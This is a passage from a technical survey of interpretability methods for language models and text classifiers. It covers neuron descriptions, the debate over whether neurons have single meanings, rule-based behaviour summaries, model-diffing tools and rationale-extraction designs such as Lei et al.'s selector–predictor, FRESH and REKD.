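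Other researchers train a model to describe activations directly in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The trained models could recover information that the other model had learned in fine-tuning, even when it did not appear in the text being processed. This is the right kind of test because a model trained to write fluent answers could otherwise guess a likely one from the topic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, count models that describe activations among the field's main tools. These models work from activations, unlike methods that summarise only a model's outputs or ask a model to explain its own answer.

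### Do single neurons have one meaning?

A one-phrase description of a neuron can be right only if the neuron has one meaning, and for years most researchers doubted that neurons did. They described many neurons as polysemantic, or responsive to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

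Many researchers therefore gave up on neurons and trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a larger set of features, each meant to have one meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports, however, that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature supposed to mean "God" might be active on any vaguely religious text.

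*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata had helped establish the old view and now works at the company Goodfire. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative values count separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. On this account, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing comes from neurons branching out during training. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

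Cammarata now describes the cat-and-car neuron as responding to V shapes. It also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The response to pool tables supports the new description, because a neuron for cats and cars would not be expected to respond to them. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata later revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

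The 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that the OpenAI project had found interpretable by its most generous measure, as thezvi pointed out in *I Can See Everything*. The models, tools and criteria all differ. In a closer comparison, reported by Hindustan Times, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model is the same, so the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools or a looser criterion. Sampling error does not explain it, since the standard error is only about two percentage points.

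Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. In his view, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata concedes part of this, writing that the share depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one considers. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. One can give almost any mixture a single meaning by choosing a general enough phrase, so settling the matter requires testing whether the phrase predicts activations on new inputs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) run this test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, and conclude that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture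 them.

Shone and Dunlap, whose work Anthropic published in November 2026, look at what a neuron adds to the model's computation instead of what activates it. In a Llama model, one neuron adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, one whose answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one whose answer is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention "John", so it leaves out the neuron's role in both answers. Descriptions from SASC or from Bills and colleagues' method could fail in the same way, because they too start from what activates a unit.

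Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different texts. However, their evidence bears more directly than most on how a model uses its neurons, because they tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they also found that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

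Other researchers still treat neurons as mixtures. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weights into parts that are easier to interpret, and Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, link concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation. They found that changing the activation only within one concept's range damaged other concepts much less than switching off the whole neuron. This would be surprising if each neuron had a single meaning at every activation strength, but it is compatible with one main meaning at high activations, which is closer to what Cammarata claims.

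For explaining a single prediction, the number of neurons involved may matter as much as their meanings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so explanations that use neurons need not be longer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A full account of one token would therefore include far more neurons in the larger model, and even if every neuron had an accurate description, a short sentence would have to leave out nearly all of them.

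## Summaries of a model's behaviour over many inputs

People who inspect a sentiment classifier often read a few highlights and draw a general conclusion, such as "negation words lower the predicted sentiment". Like a description of a neuron, this is a claim about the model as a whole, but people can make it without access to the network, using only inputs and outputs and sometimes word scores. It is hard to know whether the claim also holds for texts that nobody has looked at.

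### Counting how often a rule holds

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, write each such conclusion as a rule that a program can check. ExSum stands for "explanation summary". A rule consists of a condition that picks out certain words and a range in which the scores of those words should fall. It has three measures of quality:

coverage = share of all words that meet the condition

validity = share of those words whose scores are in the range

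sharpness = 1 − (share of all words, of any kind, whose scores are in the range)

Sharpness is measured alongside validity because any rule becomes valid if its range is wide enough. If scores run from −1 to 1 and a rule allows all of them, its validity is 100% and its sharpness is zero.

Suppose a user notices that "wonderful" scored 0.50 in one film review and concludes that strongly positive words score at least 0.50. These are four reviews with invented scores:

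| Review | Scores of its words, in order |
|---|---|
| A wonderful film about grief | 0.00, 0.50, 0.05, 0.02, −0.10 |
| Great cast and great music | 0.25, 0.05, 0.02, 0.25, 0.04 |
| It could have been great | −0.06, −0.45, −0.10, −0.07, −0.02 |
| Skip this and stay home | −0.50, −0.04, 0.01, −0.06, −0.15 |

"Wonderful" and "great" account for four of the 20 words, so the coverage is 20%. Only one of the four, an instance of "wonderful", reaches 0.50, so the validity is 25%. The others score lower because two positive words share the credit in the second review and "could have been" cancels the praise in the third. The sharpness is 95%, because only one of the 20 scores is in the range. Extending the range down to −0.05 raises the validity to 100%, but 12 of the 20 scores then fall within it, including those of "cast" and "and". The sharpness drops to 40%, and the rule barely distinguishes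 positive words from the rest.

Much the same happened with a real classifier, a version of RoBERTa with SHAP scores. In one review, "memorable" scored 0.48. Words that people had rated as even more positive made up 1.6% of the text, but only 3.1% of them scored that high. To make the rule about 90% valid, Zhou and colleagues had to extend the range down to −0.01, wide enough to include about 71% of all words (a sharpness of 28.6%). Very common words such as "the" and "of", known as stop words, should barely affect sentiment, yet only 64% of them scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

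They then used 300 sentences to write nine rules that together covered every word, and adjusted the ranges to reach about 90% validity. The last column below shows the validity that the same range would have for words picked at random, which equals one minus the sharpness.

| Words | Coverage | Validity | Random words in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | 1.2% | 89.5% | 34.9% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | 91.6% | 16.5% |
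| Strongly positive words | 5.1% | 91.9% | 60.0% |
| Stop words | 47.5% | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| All nine rules | 100% | 90.7% | 73.9% |

One of the more informative rules is that negations such as "not" and "nothing" nearly always scored below zero or just above it, whatever the sentiment of the word they modified. This is not obvious, since "not" can turn criticism into praise, as in "not bad". For all nine rules together, the gap between 90.7% and 73.9% is small, and Zhou and colleagues call their understanding of the model crude. Validity was stable, though, at 89.4% on 1,910 other sentences.

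The rules describe SHAP scores, so any faults in the scores carry over to them. For example, stop words tended to get positive scores, apparently because hiding them made sentences ungrammatical, and the model rated ungrammatical sentences more negatively. A rule can therefore be valid and sharp even when the scores it summarises are unfaithful.

The other model was a version of BERT that judged whether two questions were paraphrases, and LIME supplied the scores. A word that occurs in both questions should have a similar score in each. Reaching 90% validity required a margin of 0.07 either way when the model judged the questions to be different, and 0.18 when it judged them to be paraphrases. The ranges for other words were also wider for predicted paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model answers "different" by default and "paraphrase" only when every part of both questions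 fits.

They also simulated users who draw conclusions from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. Rules that combined prior beliefs with what the users saw were 50–66% valid even after 30 explanations. Writing a full set of rules with an interactive tool took about three hours.

### Training a model to write the rule

Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, trained a language model to summarise the behaviour of classifiers of tables. Its input is 10 to 12 rows, each listing a few features, such as a person's age and education, and the classifier's prediction. Its output is one sentence, such as "If fruit color is red, then apple". For training, a program generated the rows and the correct sentence for each of about 200,000 artificial tasks. MaNtLE can then explain a new classifier without further training, but it cannot explain classifiers of raw text.

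The best version of MaNtLE writes candidate sentences about each feature in turn and keeps the one that best reproduces the classifier's predictions. Menon and colleagues call the share of predictions this sentence reproduces on the given rows "faithfulness", and the share on new rows "simulatability". Their faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it compares only answers and not the reasoning behind them. The table gives averages over four classifiers on each of three datasets. Anchors, an older method, searches for conditions under which a prediction almost always stays the same.

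| Method | Given rows | New rows |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 53% | 51% |
| Anchors | 65% | 60% |
| MaNtLE | 72% | 55% |

MaNtLE fits the given rows best but does worse than Anchors on new ones. With so few rows and many candidate sentences, a sentence will often fit by luck. Choosing among sentences written from eight groups of ten rows improved the results. The comparison also limited every method to 15 runs of the classifier, which especially disadvantages LIME because it normally uses about 5,000.

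In a user study where LIME and Anchors could use their full budgets, the 23 participants predicted the classifier's answers better after reading MaNtLE's explanations in 46% of cases, compared with 19% for Anchors and 15% for LIME. MaNtLE's sentences were easy to apply, but they sometimes left out necessary conditions. In one artificial task, the label depended on two features together, but MaNtLE's explanation included only one and contained the word "definitely".

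*VERBA* (2025) uses a general language model for a related task, describing how two classifiers of the same table differ.

### Proposing a sentence and testing it

For text, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave the writing and the testing of a sentence to separate models. The input is two sets of texts, and the output is a ranked list of sentences about what is more often true of one set. GPT-3 reads five texts from each set and proposes a difference, such as "is more positive". Repeating this with other samples yields 60 candidates. A second model then compares 400 random pairs, each with one text from either set, and estimates

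accuracy(s) = P(x₁ fits s better than x₀)

where s is the sentence, x₁ comes from the set that it should describe and x₀ from the other. A sentence that does not separate the sets scores about 0.5. The system returns the five best.

On 54 classification datasets, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without the testing step found a description close to one written by a person 7% of the time. Testing the candidate descriptions and training both models for their roles raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%.

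Zhong and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in datasets. According to their system's descriptions, hypotheses labeled as contradictions in MNLI, another large NLI collection, more often contain "a negative statement", which matches what Gururangan and colleagues had found. In a collection of text messages, spam was described as having more hyperlinks. A classifier trained on the data might not use these patterns, so the researchers gave a spam classifier ten of their own messages about research, all containing links. It labeled all ten as spam, and none after they removed the links. Removing the links gives much better evidence about the classifier than the description alone.

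Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state a goal so that the system does not report true but useless differences, such as that highly graded essays "achieve higher scores". They set aside half of the texts for the final test, because a description can by chance fit the texts that suggested it. Their 675 problems include comparing the outputs of two language models, and comparing the inputs a model gets right with those it gets wrong. They warn that the system finds correlations, not causes.

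### Language models that describe other language models

Most researchers get a description of a language model by giving a sample of its outputs to a different model, which writes the description. Asking the model to describe itself would be simpler, but *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found in nine evaluations that such descriptions mostly fit AI assistants in general.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal et al., 2024) uses GPT-4o to propose traits on which two models differ, such as formal versus friendly, and two other models to judge pairs of answers on each trait. On real conversations, these judgements predicted which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but which answer users preferred only 61% of the time. In a comparison of answers by people and by GPT-3.5, the method found most of the differences that human annotators had listed, but missed that GPT-3.5 makes up facts, perhaps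 because GPT-4o does too.

*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to summarise another model's strengths and weaknesses in a subject. A third model then had to match two such summaries to two sets of answers. In high-school physics it was right 73% of the time, but assigning the better answers to the model with the higher overall score was right 70% of the time. In biology, both figures were 62%. For this task, the summaries therefore added little to knowing which model was stronger.

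Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model before and after a change. They group prompts by topic and collect both models' responses. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a sentence describing how they differ. A second language model reads that sentence and one response to a new prompt, without being told which model wrote the response, and scores which model the response fits better. These scores are used to calculate an AUC, the probability that they rank a response from one model and a response from the other in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. A sentence counts as validated if it passes a statistical test that allows for the number of sentences tried.

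To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas. The sentences had an average AUC of 0.94 on new prompts from the same group and 0.88 on other groups. For about 65% of the groups, the method produced a sentence that identified the persona. The researchers then examined three real changes, using both questions about personality and values and BOLD, a collection of prompts for the model to complete.

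| Change to the model | Validated, personality and values | Validated, BOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 |

The edited model's outputs often drifted to Albania, Belarus and the USSR, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. One of the edited facts was about Tirana, Albania's capital. A standard yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change in the model.

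Pope and colleagues caution that a validated sentence can still be partly wrong. Many of their sentences describe several differences, because more cues make it easier to tell the models apart. If one cue is enough to do that, the sentence can pass validation even when another cue is wrong.

### Short statements and accurate ones

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, separate how often a description applies from how often it is right:

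frequency = share of prompts on which one model shows the behaviour more than the other

accuracy = share of those prompts on which it is the model that the description names

One of the models studied was a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice. The description that it gives harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of 500 everyday prompts (3.4%). Scoring descriptions by frequency alone would have ranked this important one near the bottom.

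The wording of a summary also affects how useful it is. Two methods detected the same change between versions of Gemini, but one described it as more tables and the other as more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The second description is precise but doesn't make clear that the characters form tables, while "gives better responses" would be too vague to check. *BehaviorBox* (2025) gives fairly detailed descriptions, labeling groups of words in context that one language model predicts better than another.

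A more detailed summary can be less accurate on new inputs. For the paraphrase model, Zhou and colleagues compared their 11 rules with more than 2,000 from a program that gave each word its own range. Both sets were about 90% valid on the sentences used to set the ranges. On new sentences, the 11 rules were still 90.0% valid, but the program's rules were 84.4% valid and did not cover 17.7% of the words.

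*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for summarising how language models screen prompts for harmful content. Another language model suggests concepts for and against each decision, and the method keeps only those supported by words that LIME scored as important. When one screening model wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish, the explanation was that the question was harmful because of "cutting off heads", despite the "culinary context". The method then merges many such explanations into general rules.

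The rules matched the decisions of one screening model, Granite Guardian, on 71% to 98% of prompts, depending on the dataset. But people predicted a screening model's decisions with only 60% accuracy after reading rules of this kind, compared with 58% after reading rules from an older method based on single words. With 18 participants and ten prompts each, the study could not have detected a small difference. Still, 60% is low for a yes-or-no decision, and Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

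### New kinds of input

Suppose an NLI classifier has labeled every hypothesis containing "sleeping" a contradiction. Both "it responds to the word 'sleeping'" and "it responds to people being inactive" fit these outputs. If "sleeping" is the only sign of inactivity in the data, more examples from the same source cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Distinguishing them requires a new kind of input, such as "The man is resting", which describes inactivity without the word "sleeping".

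The choice of prompts can change the conclusion. Pope and colleagues would have concluded from the questions on personality and values alone that removing a model's knowledge of Harry Potter had no side effects, but on BOLD the changed model more often gave incomplete or wrong answers. For the model with ten edited facts, sentences validated on the personality questions had an average AUC of 0.63 within their own group of prompts and 0.57 on the other groups, not far above chance.

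These methods can also miss a behaviour entirely. Kempf and colleagues tested a Gemma model that others had trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither of their methods detected this, because few everyday prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal the assumption, and it seldom did so even then. Both methods instead identified shorter and less detailed responses, which were a real change but only a side effect of the training.

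## Extracting a rationale from the input

Highlights and summaries describe an already trained model, so they can be wrong about it. An alternative is to train a model that must choose a few words of its input and predict from those words alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that most later work builds on. The goal was rationales that were short, consisted of phrases rather than isolated words, and were enough for nearly the same prediction as the full text.

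### A selector and a predictor

Lei and colleagues' main task was to predict ratings from beer reviews. The reviews came from the website BeerAdvocate, where users also give separate ratings for aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. Lei and colleagues rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1.

The model consists of two networks, a selector and a predictor (Lei and colleagues call them the generator and the encoder). The selector reads the review in both directions and gives each word a probability. A program then draws a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) for each word according to its probability. The resulting list of ones and zeros is the mask, z. In the simpler version of the selector, each draw is independent of the others, so the probability of a whole mask for review x is a product:

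p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × … × p(zₙ | x)

In the other version, each probability also depends on the earlier draws, which helps the selector pick out whole phrases. The predictor receives only the words marked 1 and predicts the rating from them.

The training data contain reviews and ratings but no labels for which words to select, so the selector gets its feedback through the predictor. A mask is good if the predictor comes close to the true rating using only the words the mask keeps.

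### The cost of a mask

Accuracy alone would not produce a useful rationale, because the selector could simply keep the whole review. Lei and colleagues therefore added two penalties:

cost(z) = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of kept words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. In the tests on individual aspects, λ₁ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ was twice as large.

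In an invented example, the review "It looks dull but smells of fresh coffee" has a true smell rating of 0.8. λ₁ is 0.0003, λ₂ is 0.0006, and the predictor outputs 0.7 with either of two masks.

| | Scattered mask | Continuous mask |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| Kept words | It, dull, smells, fresh | smells of fresh coffee |
| Prediction error | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Penalty for four kept words | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
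| Penalty for switches | 7 × 0.0006 = 0.0042 | 1 × 0.0006 = 0.0006 |
| Total cost | 0.0154 | 0.0118 |

If the continuous mask left the prediction 0.1 from the true rating, the scattered mask would have to bring it within 0.08 to have the lower cost.

The penalty for switches also keeps filler words in the rationale. Dropping "of" from the continuous mask would remove a penalty of 0.0003 for the word but add one of 0.0012 for two more switches. A word can therefore be in the rationale because of its neighbours, even if it makes no difference to the prediction.

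### Learning from sampled masks

Networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. Drawing the mask at random prevents the selector from learning this way. Suppose the selector gives "fresh" a 0.60 probability of being kept, and the program draws a 1. If a small change to a weight raises the probability to 0.61, the same random number still gives a 1, and the predictor receives the same words. The loss stays the same, so the ordinary gradient for the selector is zero, even if keeping "fresh" more often would help.

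The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with the probabilities. But a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks, which for a beer review of average length (145 words) is more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient of the average from a few sampled masks. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the selector's weights, they use

∇ Σ_z p(z | x) cost(z) = Σ_z cost(z) ∇p(z | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) cost(z) ∇log p(z | x)

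The last step works because ∇log p equals ∇p divided by p. The result is again an average over masks, weighted by their probability under the selector. The program can therefore estimate it by drawing a few masks, multiplying the cost of each by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. This requires differentiating only log p(z | x), which is a smooth function of the selector's weights, and not the random draw itself. This method is called REINFORCE.

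The gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose the input is one word, which the selector keeps with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.01 with the word and 0.04 without it. The true gradient with respect to this probability is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, so training should raise the probability. A sample that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.01 × (1/0.5) = 0.02, and a sample that drops it gives 0.04 × (−1/0.5) = −0.08. These average to −0.03, but the first has the wrong sign. In a real review, a single loss value is the feedback for well over a hundred choices at once.

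The predictor is easier to train because it is an ordinary network with a short input once the program has drawn a mask. The program only has to average the predictor's gradient over the sampled masks.

### Results on beer reviews

The ratings for different aspects of a beer are strongly correlated, so a model could predict the smell rating from words about the taste. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen because the other ratings were poor predictors of that aspect's rating. They tested the rationales on 994 reviews in which people had labeled each sentence with the aspects it described. The table gives the share of selected words that were in sentences about the right aspect.

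| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector, draws depend on earlier ones | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Selector, independent draws | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Words with the most attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Linear classifier's top words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

All four methods selected about the same amount of text, 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

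These figures measure agreement with annotators, not faithfulness. The labels record what each sentence is about, but not which words affected the predicted rating. In a sentence about smell, the word "the" counts as much as "coffee". If Lei and colleagues had trained on all the reviews, the selector might have picked words about taste to predict smell. Its score would then have fallen, even though the rationale would still have shown exactly which words the predictor received.

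Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, make the same point with a hypothetical model that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. No doctor would mark the hospital's name as evidence, but the name would be a good rationale because it reflects what the model learned and shows the reader why the prediction is unreliable. Dai and Goebel prefer to measure prediction accuracy when the model may use only a fixed share of the input. This is a fairer test of whether the selected words are informative, but it doesn't test faithfulness either.

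Lei and colleagues ran a test of this kind on AskUbuntu, a forum where many users ask similar questions. A model that kept 11.6% of the words in the question bodies scored 54.6 at finding similar questions, slightly better than the 53.0 scored by a model that used the whole bodies. A model that used only the titles scored 60.0. Some of the selected words came from error messages, which titles usually leave out.

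A model can classify text accurately while selecting words that poorly match those people mark as the rationale. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) reran the 2016 design on hotel reviews. It classified the service as good or bad with 96.5% accuracy, but only 41.0% of the words it selected matched those that people had marked. The researchers attribute this to the training objective, which gives little reward for completing a rationale. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to predict a positive label, so adding the other half barely reduces the prediction error. In their tests on beer reviews, the gains slowed once about 60% of the input consisted of words from the human rationale.

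### What the design guarantees

The main argument for the design is that words left out of the rationale cannot reach the predictor, which Liu, Deng and colleagues call "certification of exclusion". LIME and attention don't guarantee this, because a word with a score near zero is still part of the model's input. The design also avoids the usual objection to deleting words, that a model may behave strangely on incomplete texts, because the predictor learns from such texts throughout training.

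The guarantee covers only the words that the mask drops. It does not imply that every kept word mattered, as "of" in the coffee example shows, or reveal how the predictor combined the kept words. It also does not cover the selector, which reads the whole text, so a dropped word can still affect the prediction by changing which other words the selector keeps. The guarantee applies only to a model built this way, so it cannot be used to explain the predictions of an existing classifier that reads everything.

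### Masks with values between 0 and 1

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, changed the mask so that ordinary gradients could reach the selector. For each word, their selector produces two positive numbers, a and b, instead of a probability. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), t = −0.1 + 1.2k, z = min(1, max(0, t))

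The first formula gives a value between 0 and 1 whose distribution depends on a and b. The second stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, about 16% of draws are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1.

The randomness now comes from u, which does not depend on the selector. If u is 0.5 and a and b are both 0.5, then z is 0.575. If a small change to the selector raises a to 0.6, z rises to 0.643 for the same u. The predictor's input is the word's vector multiplied by z, so the prediction shifts slightly and the program can compute a gradient in the normal way.

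A word with a mask value of 0.575 is only partly present. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a value above 0 as selected, so the guarantee still holds for words with a value of 0. They also let the user set a target share of the text to select, and training adjusts the penalty, rather than keeping it fixed, until the expected share matches the target.

On the beer reviews, 98.1% of the words selected for appearance were in sentences about appearance, compared with 94.8% in the researchers' own rerun of the 2016 design. The figures were 96.8% and 95.1% for smell, and 89.8% and 80.5% for palate, which was the hardest of the three aspects and showed the largest gain. Both methods selected the same amount of text.

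Bastings and colleagues also replaced the attention weights in the decomposable attention model, the inference model in NLIZE, with these masks. Only 8.5% of the links between premise words and hypothesis words stayed above zero, and accuracy on SNLI fell just from 86.5% to 85.5%. Ordinary attention gives every link some weight, so a user of NLIZE has to set a link to zero by hand to find out whether the prediction depends on it. With the masks, most links are already at zero when the model makes its prediction.

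### Training the parts separately

Smooth masks make the gradient less noisy, but the selector and predictor still have to learn together. Early in training, the selector picks poor words and the predictor learns to predict from them. Better words may then give worse predictions, because the predictor has had little training on them, so the selector keeps picking the poor ones. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this problem interlocking.

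A stronger network does not necessarily select better rationales. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that rationales for the smell of beers matched human ones less well when the 2016 design used BERT (an F1 score of 32.0) than when it used a small recurrent network (41.8). They attribute this to the way each layer of a transformer mixes information between words, which makes the words' vectors so similar by the last layer that the selector has trouble telling them apart.

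FRESH, which Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) presented in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoids joint training altogether. Its four creators had been on opposite sides of the dispute over attention, Jain and Wallace on one and Wiegreffe and Pinter on the other. FRESH works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts, and score the words of each text with any existing method, such as attention, gradients or LIME.
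2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the unbroken passage with the highest total score, up to a fixed length. Optionally, train a separate network to imitate these choices.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever receives the kept words.

The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier. Even if attention doesn't accurately reflect how that classifier works, users see the predictions of the new classifier, which receives only the selected words.

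The table compares F1 scores for the best version of each method. All the models used BERT or a close relative.

| Task and share of words kept | Full text | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences, 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles, 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials, 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
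| Answers to questions about a passage, 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH was also much more consistent. On the single sentences, the jointly trained 2016 design scored between 0.47 and 0.84 in five runs that differed only in their random starting point, while FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82. The 2016 design's best run beat every FRESH run, which suggests that its main weakness on this task is unreliable training.

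Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 film reviews from the rationales alone. The readers got 92% right with unbroken passages from FRESH, 88% with passages from the 2016 design and 99% with passages that other people had chosen. But they got 84% right with random passages of the same length, so even a random 30% of a film review is usually enough to reveal its sentiment.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot show why it selected a particular rationale or how the new classifier uses it. The selection depends on the first classifier and the scoring method, which the guarantee does not cover.

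### One model that scores its own words

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, object that the selector in the 2016 design can determine the answer instead of explaining it, and that a classifier restricted to a few words is often less accurate. They therefore have a single transformer read the full text and return both a label and, for each word and class, a score between 0 and 1.

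The model learns to classify in the usual way. To train the scores, the program makes two altered copies of the text. In one, a word with a score of 0.8 becomes a mixture of 80% of its own vector and 20% of a blank one. In the other, the proportions are reversed. The program runs both copies through the same model and adjusts the scores so that the model predicts the correct label from the first copy and gives that label a low probability on the second. It does not train the model to classify the altered copies better. Because the blending is gradual, the method needs no random draws. Each word's score also affects its neighbours' scores, as in MaRC, an earlier method by the same researchers that favours long passages.

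On film reviews, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.975, compared with 0.930 for the 2016 design. Its rationales scored 0.851 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.210 for the 2016 design and 0.827 for Shapley values, which take hundreds of runs of the model to compute. On a harder task, identifying the hypothesis that a biology abstract addresses, its rationales again scored best of all the methods for comprehensiveness, but they scored worse for sufficiency than both the 2016 design and Shapley values.

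This classifier reads every word, so the method no longer guarantees that a word with a score of zero had no influence on the label. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that their rationales are more faithful because the classifier does not depend on them, but for the same reason nothing forces the rationales and the classifier to agree. Their agreement has to be tested, and the scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency are less impressive than they look, because the method was trained for nearly the same properties that these metrics measure.

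### Learning from a teacher's selections

REKD, the method that Dai and Goebel introduced in January 2026, returns to the original design and gives the selector more guidance. They describe joint training as a chicken-and-egg problem, since the selector needs a good predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs good words to learn the task. Small networks find this especially hard. REKD first trains a large selector and predictor, the teacher, and then trains a small pair, the student, to minimise

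α × (student's own cost) + (1 − α) × (difference from the teacher)

The difference between teacher and student has two parts. One compares their probabilities for each label, and the other compares their scores for keeping each word. The constant α sets how much the student learns from its own attempts.

REKD makes its random draws with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, variants of which are now standard in this field. The predictor receives a mask of ones and zeros, but the program computes the gradient as if the mask had contained intermediate values. A setting called the temperature controls how close these values are to 0 or 1. For example, if the selector's score for keeping a word is 2 higher than its score for dropping it, the value without the random noise is 0.60 at a temperature of 5 and almost exactly 1 at 0.1. The temperature falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the student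 first learns the teacher's rough preferences and later its definite choices.

Dai and Goebel tested REKD on film reviews with three sizes of BERT, keeping about 10% of the words. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| Model | Full text | 10% of words, no teacher | 10% of words, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (the teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

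Both students did better with a tenth of the words than the same networks did with the full text. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain strong patterns that the small networks had not learned on their own. But the students also learned from the teacher's predictions, while the full-text networks had no teacher. A fairer comparison would be with a small network that reads the whole review and learns from the teacher's predictions.

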